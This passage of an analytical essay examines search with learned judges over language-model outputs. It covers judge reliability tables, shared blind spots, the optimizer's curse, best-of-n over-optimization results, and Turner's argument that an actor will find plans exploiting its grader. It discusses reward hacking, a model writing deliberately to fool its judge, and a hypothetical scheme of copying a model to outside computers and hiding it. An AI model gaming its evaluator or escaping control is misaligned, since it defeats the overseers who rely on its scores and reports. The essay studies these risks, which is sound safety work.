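Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers strengthens these habits when they lead to correct answers. It also trains the model's judgement on its own attempts, whereas a separate PRM may have learned from another model's work.

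This kind of search needs less foresight than beam search. An agent doesn't need to know early which approach will work if it eventually recognises a dead end and can identify the answer when it finds it, as some of the agents in *Last Step Matters* did. But an agent with poor foresight spends time on approaches that fail, and on a long task it may try so many of them that it runs out of time.

The argument about risk depends on where the search happens. Backtracking within a single output is part of the model's base policy, so it doesn't cause the model to diverge from that policy, and developers see its results when they test the model. Adding an external search can still produce behavior well beyond what they have seen, if the search's judge is good enough.

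### How reliable a judge would have to be

Suppose that a search makes T choices and can't undo any of them. By the survival formula, a 90% chance of staying viable requires a loss per choice of at most

1 − 0.9^(1/T),

which is about 1% for 10 choices, 0.1% for 100 and 0.01% for 1,000.

AUROC translates into these terms if it compares candidates for the same step of the same task. Like the earlier examples, the table assumes that exactly one candidate is viable, the search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, and errors are independent and normally distributed.

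| AUROC | Wrong choice, 2 candidates | Survival over 10 choices | Wrong choice, 16 candidates | Survival over 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15% | 20% | 59% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 60% | 30% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 90% | 9% | 40% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 99% | 1.2% | 89% |

Precog-RM reached an AUROC of 0.95 on only one combination of model and benchmark, when judging complete runs. Even with that AUROC, a search with 16 candidates per step would have a 3% chance of surviving ten choices. Raising that chance to 90% would require an AUROC slightly above 0.999.

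Real searches can often work with a much less reliable judge, because they can keep several candidates and a capable generator can repair a mistake after the judge has accepted it. Only errors that can't be undone limit the search, so a longer task doesn't necessarily need a more reliable judge. A week-long task may involve hundreds of decisions but only five that the agent can't revisit.

Each time the number of irreversible choices doubles, the judge's loss per choice has to halve to keep the same chance of success. Suppose that a search now survives 90% of the time, the number of choices doubles every six months, and the loss per choice halves every year. Survival would fall to 66% after two years and 19% after four. If instead the number of choices doubled every year and the loss per choice halved every six months, survival would rise to 97% after two years.

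Nobody has measured both rates for the same kind of task. On ProcessBench, the average F1 score rose from 61.9 for GPT-4o to 87.9 for o1-mini, which OpenAI released a few months later. The distance from a perfect score shrank by about two-thirds. If a search's losses shrank as much, the search could make three times as many choices with the same chance of success. But F1 on finished mathematics solutions doesn't measure irreversible loss, and the *TASTE* results show no comparable progress in judging research proposals.

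A stronger generator can write more before it needs a score, so a search has fewer choices to make on a given task, and more of its candidates will be viable. But people will also give stronger models harder tasks, including ones with more decisions that can't be undone. Searches could therefore stay near the limit of what their judges can handle, even as both judges and generators improve.

### When generator and judge share blind spots

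The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the generator's, which is doubtful when the same model does both jobs. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the mistakes in other models' work, and a search gives it 100 flawed candidates. If the errors are independent, about ten candidates pass. But if 30 of the 100 contain a misconception that the judge shares, it may accept all 30, along with about seven of the others. A benchmark built from other models' solutions wouldn't reveal this.

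Shared blind spots can also cause false prunes. If a model rarely proposes a technique because it underestimates its value, a judge with the same training may give that technique a low score. The search then discards outputs that the base policy seldom writes and stays closer to ordinary behaviour than the bounds on divergence would allow, which supports the optimist's view. But the judge needn't share every blind spot, since a model may score a clever step highly even if it would almost never have written it.

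Training can make the problem worse. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that models, their judges and the systems that generate their tasks may adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stalls or falls. The judge's scores would then keep rising without the work improving. A judge from another company might help, but Zhao and colleagues caution that models from different companies can also agree because they share preferences.

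## When the scores are wrong, does search stall or drift towards harm?

Some errors in intermediate scores only hold search back, as the optimist's reply assumes, but others don't. If a judge's errors are random, the search wastes computation and its output stays close to the base policy's. If the judge consistently overrates some feature, that feature accumulates in the output, which can end up far from the base policy's without any improvement on the task.

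### Stalling and drifting

If a judge's scores are pure noise, redrawn at every judgement, then picking the top-scoring candidate is a random choice. The search stalls, and even after a thousand rounds its output is an ordinary sample from the base policy.

Now suppose the scores carry some information. Let score and quality be normally distributed with correlation ρ, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. A candidate with score s then has an expected quality of ρs. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77, so best-of-16 raises true quality by 0.88 standard deviations if ρ is 0.5, but by only 0.35 if ρ is 0.2.

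Quality rises by the same amount whether the rest of the score is fresh noise or fixed bias, but fixed bias also increases whatever else the judge rewards. Suppose the rest of the score comes from a confident tone that is unrelated to quality. With ρ at 0.5, best-of-16 makes the tone 1.53 standard deviations more confident, which is more than it raises quality.

These shifts add up over many rounds. Suppose an output has ten independent blocks, the search picks the best of 16 candidates for each, and the quality and tone of the whole are sums over the blocks. The average shift is ten times as large as for one block, while the ordinary variation between outputs is only √10 times as large. The table gives the one-round shift in standard deviations of a single block and the ten-round shifts in standard deviations of whole outputs.

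| Correlation of score with quality | Quality, one round | Quality, ten rounds | Tone, ten rounds, fresh noise | Tone, ten rounds, fixed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.88 | +2.8 | 0 | +4.8 |
| 0.2 | +0.35 | +1.1 | 0 | +5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5.6 |

The biased search's average output is 4.8 standard deviations too confident, a level the base policy would reach less than once in a million outputs. In the last row, the search makes no progress on its task, but a fixed bias still moves it as far as the KL divergence bounds allow.

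A developer can partly distinguish fresh noise from a fixed bias by scoring the winner again. If the scores are pure fresh noise, the winner's average score falls from 1.77 to zero, whereas with a fixed bias the second score is as high as the first.

Drifting doesn't have to lower quality, and in this example it never does, because a confident tone does no harm. Quality falls only if the overrated feature is harmful, at least in large amounts. Suppose ρ is 0.5, and an output's true value is its quality minus 0.2 times the square of its distance from a normal tone. If the search selects only three of the ten blocks, the output is about 0.4 better than an ordinary one. If it selects six, the gain has almost gone, and if it selects all ten, the output is about 1.8 worse. This happens because the benefit grows in proportion to the number of blocks selected, while the harm grows with the square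 of that number.

Real judges usually make both kinds of error, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a way to isolate fixed bias when training a model. The researchers start with a checker that judges every step correctly, then introduce a specific flaw in how it assesses the task, rather than random errors, so they can trace any damage to that flaw.

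### The optimizer's curse

When someone picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and studied it in decision analysis, which helps organisations compare options such as investments. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average.

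The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported. But it is the best of the three options 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. With true values two standard deviations apart, the average shortfall is 0.21 and the chosen option is the best 92% of the time.

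The curse is therefore a reason to distrust the winner's score, but not always a reason to choose differently. Smith and Winkler correct for it by adjusting each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. This can change the order of the estimates, but only if some are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. An estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 1.2 with an error variance of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8 and becomes the better choice.

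Some scores in a search are normally less reliable than others, because learned judges tend to be least accurate on unfamiliar work. Ranking by score alone therefore gives unfamiliar candidates an unfair advantage. The adjustment would remove that advantage, but only with accurate estimates of how unreliable each score is, and researchers have had mixed results in producing them. The adjustment also can't correct a fixed bias that nobody has noticed.

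### When best-of-n makes answers worse

To measure over-optimization, researchers need to know the true quality of every output, which is usually too expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its verdicts, and then selected outputs by the proxies' scores. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

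d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks when d is α/2β and is back where it started when d is α/β. This is the same pattern as in the example of the confident tone, with a benefit that grows steadily and a cost that grows with the square. Larger language models gained less from selection, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance from the base policy.

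More training data helps the proxy, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the largest gain in gold score each allowed. The gains fit a straight line against √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this range, M rises 500-fold but √(log M) rises by only 40%. By the same formula, another increase of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

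Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as n grows, the average true quality under best-of-n can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call over-optimization inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. The outcome depends on the true quality of the highest-scoring outputs.

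Even if only the highest scores are wrong, searching over more candidates can make the results much worse. Suppose an output's true quality equals its rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, except that the top 5% are worthless. Average quality is then 0.45 for a single sample, 0.62 for the highest-scoring of 4, 0.39 for the highest-scoring of 16 and 0.04 for the highest-scoring of 64. Quality falls because a search over 64 candidates almost always picks one of the worthless 5%, even though the scores are exactly right for all other outputs.

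Khalaf and colleagues propose stopping at the peak, either by limiting n or by choosing less greedily among the samples. In an artificial test where the judge was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses, choosing less greedily raised true quality by about 10% over best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. But finding the peak requires true scores for a sample of outputs. Developers can get these for chat replies, but not easily for plans whose results take years to appear.

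Huang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper described how best-of-n exploits a reward model's flaws, proved a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. Ignoring logarithms, the limit is the sum of a term proportional to 1/N and a term proportional to ε√N, where N is the number of samples and ε is the judge's typical error on ordinary outputs. Drawing more samples raises the chance of including a good answer, but also of including a badly overrated one. The limit is smallest when N is proportional to ε^(−2/3), so cutting the judge's error to an eighth only quadruples the best number of samples under this limit.

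They also tested four reward models as judges for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single attempt. GSM8K and MATH are the mathematics problem sets described earlier, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Judge | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
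| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Only the smallest judge made the model worse than its base policy, and only the drop in accuracy on GSM8K was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. With the other three judges, the model still did better than its base policy after this extreme selection, although accuracy may have been higher with fewer samples. The largest judge wasn't always the best. So in a single round of selection, an imperfect judge usually limits the improvement rather than making the model worse.

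Sequential search is harder to protect, and a proof in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) helps explain why. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so it can raise the judge's error rate by a factor of at most about n. If the judge misranks 0.1% of ordinary pairs, choosing the best of 16 outputs can raise that to roughly 1.6%. But ten rounds of best-of-16 can make an output up to 16^10 (about 1.1 trillion) times as likely. This is a worst case, but it means that a low error rate on ordinary outputs doesn't guarantee a low error rate in a long search.

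Sriraman and Block also give a simple way to stop quality from falling as the number of samples grows. Their method picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the samples, such as the best 100 out of 1,600, instead of returning the top scorer. With that fraction, no output becomes more than about 16 times as likely as it was under the model alone, however many samples the model draws. If a search applied this rule at every step, the factor of 16 would still compound.

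Standard best-of-n is provably close to the best possible method, provided that n is well chosen and success means win-rate, the share of comparisons in which an output beats an ordinary one. Win-rate is a sensible measure for chat replies but suits safety less well, because a slightly worse output and a disastrous one each count as one loss. A rare disaster therefore hardly affects the win-rate.

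How far quality can fall depends on whether the judge's errors are related to quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a simulation in which each score was the true value plus an independent error, with up to 65,536 samples. With normally distributed errors, the true value of the highest-scoring sample kept rising as the number of samples grew. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which often produces enormous values, the highest-scoring sample was hardly better than an average one, so search stalled. Independent errors can't make the selected sample worse than a random one on average, because a higher true value can only improve a candidate's chances of selection. Selection does harm only if the judge overrates bad outputs in particular.

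Best-of-n also optimises the score less aggressively than training does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of scores with occasional extreme values, the expected score can rise only slowly with n. This rules out the most severe failure, in which the score soars while true quality does not improve, as can happen in reinforcement learning.

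### Plans that fool their grader

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, used the optimizer's curse to argue against a common proposal for building safe AI, in which one part of a system, the actor, suggests plans and another, the grader, predicts how good their results would be. Turner objected that the actor is optimizing for high grades rather than good results. If it is capable enough, it will search for plans that get high grades by exploiting the grader's errors. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a wide enough search will almost certainly find some that do this.

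Turner compares two schoolboys. One wants to work hard and behave well, while the other wants to carry out whatever plan his mother would rate most highly. At first they act alike. Then the second boy learns that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher, which slightly raises her opinion of any plan that takes him near the gym. He starts working less and spending more time there. As he becomes cleverer, he finds stranger ways to exploit her judgement, such as an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan full marks.

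Turner did not conclude that all planning is dangerous. People usually think of two or three sensible options and pick one, rather than search every imaginable plan for the one that would feel best. An AI that cared directly about a result could plan the same way. It would also have a reason to avoid ideas likely to deceive it, because acting on them would make the result worse.

One reply was that considering few plans isn't safe in itself. If a system compares only three plans and one of them is extremely effective, some earlier process must have filtered out the poor ones, and it may have used the wrong criterion. Similarly, a language model search that compares two candidates per step adds little selection, but the model that writes the candidates may have been trained at length on a flawed reward. Turner's alternative carries a similar risk, because training might give the AI values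 slightly different from the intended ones.

Other commenters doubted that developers could give up wide searches and still compete with rivals who used them. Opinions also differed on whether a grader could keep up with the actor. A grader might see both the plan and all the reasoning behind it, and might improve along with the actor. But Turner thought that developers were very unlikely to secure a grader against an actor of similar intelligence, and that it was unwise to build a system whose parts worked against each other.

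The exchange closest to the optimist's argument was about what extreme selection would produce. One commenter compared asking a language model for a 600-token essay in praise of a company with searching for the highest-scoring 600 tokens. They suggested that the search might return the word "good" repeated hundreds of times. Such failures are useless but harmless. Another participant agreed that this could happen, but expected a more capable system to find outputs with large effects on the world.

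Searches by current language models lie between Turner's two extremes. Ten rounds of best-of-16 sample only 160 blocks, so they will mostly find flaws that turn up in ordinary sampling, like those in the best-of-n experiments. However, a model that can predict its judge's scores and is trying to score highly could deliberately write for that judge, and would need few candidates to succeed. Experiments that sample from an ordinary base policy provide little evidence about this case.

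### Does bad judgement make a search safe?

The optimist can accept that searches drift and still expect little harm. A harmful scheme with many steps, such as copying a model to outside computers and keeping it hidden there, is itself a long task, so a search has to separate promising partial schemes from hopeless ones, just as it does with a long proof. At the 5% loss per step used earlier, a greedy search would complete only about 0.6% of 100-step schemes. A judge that overrates confident prose or long answers doesn't help the search find such a scheme, because a random collection of overrated features is very unlikely to form a working plan.

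The over-optimised outputs in the experiments fit this view, since they were wrong answers and poor replies, not schemes. But the models were small and had no means of doing serious damage, so the experiments couldn't have shown anything else.

The optimist's case that bad scores lead to safety also depends on judges being as bad at recognising progress in harmful tasks as in useful ones. That is doubtful for tasks that are easy to test, such as breaking into computers. A low success rate is also less reassuring when many searches are running. If 10,000 searches pursued a 100-step scheme at that loss rate, about 60 would complete it. But a search would pursue such a scheme only if its scores rewarded doing so, so what the judge measures matters as much as how accurately it measures it.

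An agent can do some kinds of harm in a single action, such as deleting a database or publishing private data. If a search carries out its candidate actions for real, poor scoring doesn't reduce this risk, because a search that wanders performs as many actions as one that succeeds. With 16 candidates in each of 30 rounds, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that each action does irreversible damage, the chance of at least one accident is about 4.7%. Developers can avoid most of this risk by running candidates in an isolated copy of the system.

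The pessimist's main argument requires only that a system measure progress on a narrow goal very well, even if it measures what people care about badly or not at all. Its search then makes real progress towards the goal without stalling or wandering, while its side effects change in ways that the scores don't measure.

In that case a better judge can make a search more dangerous. In the earlier example of ten rounds of best-of-16, suppose that outputs with more progress on the goal also tend to have worse side effects, with a correlation of 0.2, and that side effects are serious in one ordinary output in 1,000. If the judge measures progress perfectly, the search raises that rate to about one in 44. If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with progress, and the rest is noise, the rate is about one in 490. Serious side effects are rarer with the poor judge only because the search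 makes less progress on the goal.

If progress on the goal were negatively correlated with harm, the same search would make serious side effects rarer, and if the two were uncorrelated, it would leave them unchanged. The pessimist therefore needs evidence that progress tends to bring harm, and this claim is the least tested part of the argument. It is implausible for some goals, such as sorting a list faster. It is easier to believe for goals such as increasing sales or the time people spend on an app, where deceiving or pressuring customers can be effective.

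The other part, that scores can be accurate on a narrow goal, has much better support. The searches for faster programs and larger mathematical constructions succeeded because their evaluators measured the goal directly. Such goals are usually only part of what people want. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a very simple example from training. A model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker tests only the last pair, so an answer with the first five pairs wrong can earn the same reward as a correct one. If a model got each pair right 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 26% of its answers would be correct. Keeping only the answers that pass would raise this to just 33%, while the recorded success rate would rise to 100%.

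A check on the finished work can still protect people, even if every intermediate score ignores side effects. In the example with a perfect judge of progress, a final check that caught 95% of the seriously harmful outputs would bring their rate back to about one in 880, close to where it began. But the check would have to work as well on the search's outputs as on ordinary ones, and developers can't establish that by testing it on ordinary outputs alone.

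An experiment could separate these possibilities by running the same search for more and more rounds while tracking the judge's score, true success on the task, and side effects that the judge doesn't measure. Neither success nor side effects would change if the search stalled, while a drifting search would keep changing its outputs without succeeding more often. If the pessimist is right, success and harmful side effects would rise together. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes part of this comparison for training by separating gains in reward from gains in correctness. The studies of best-of-n stop at a single round of selection.
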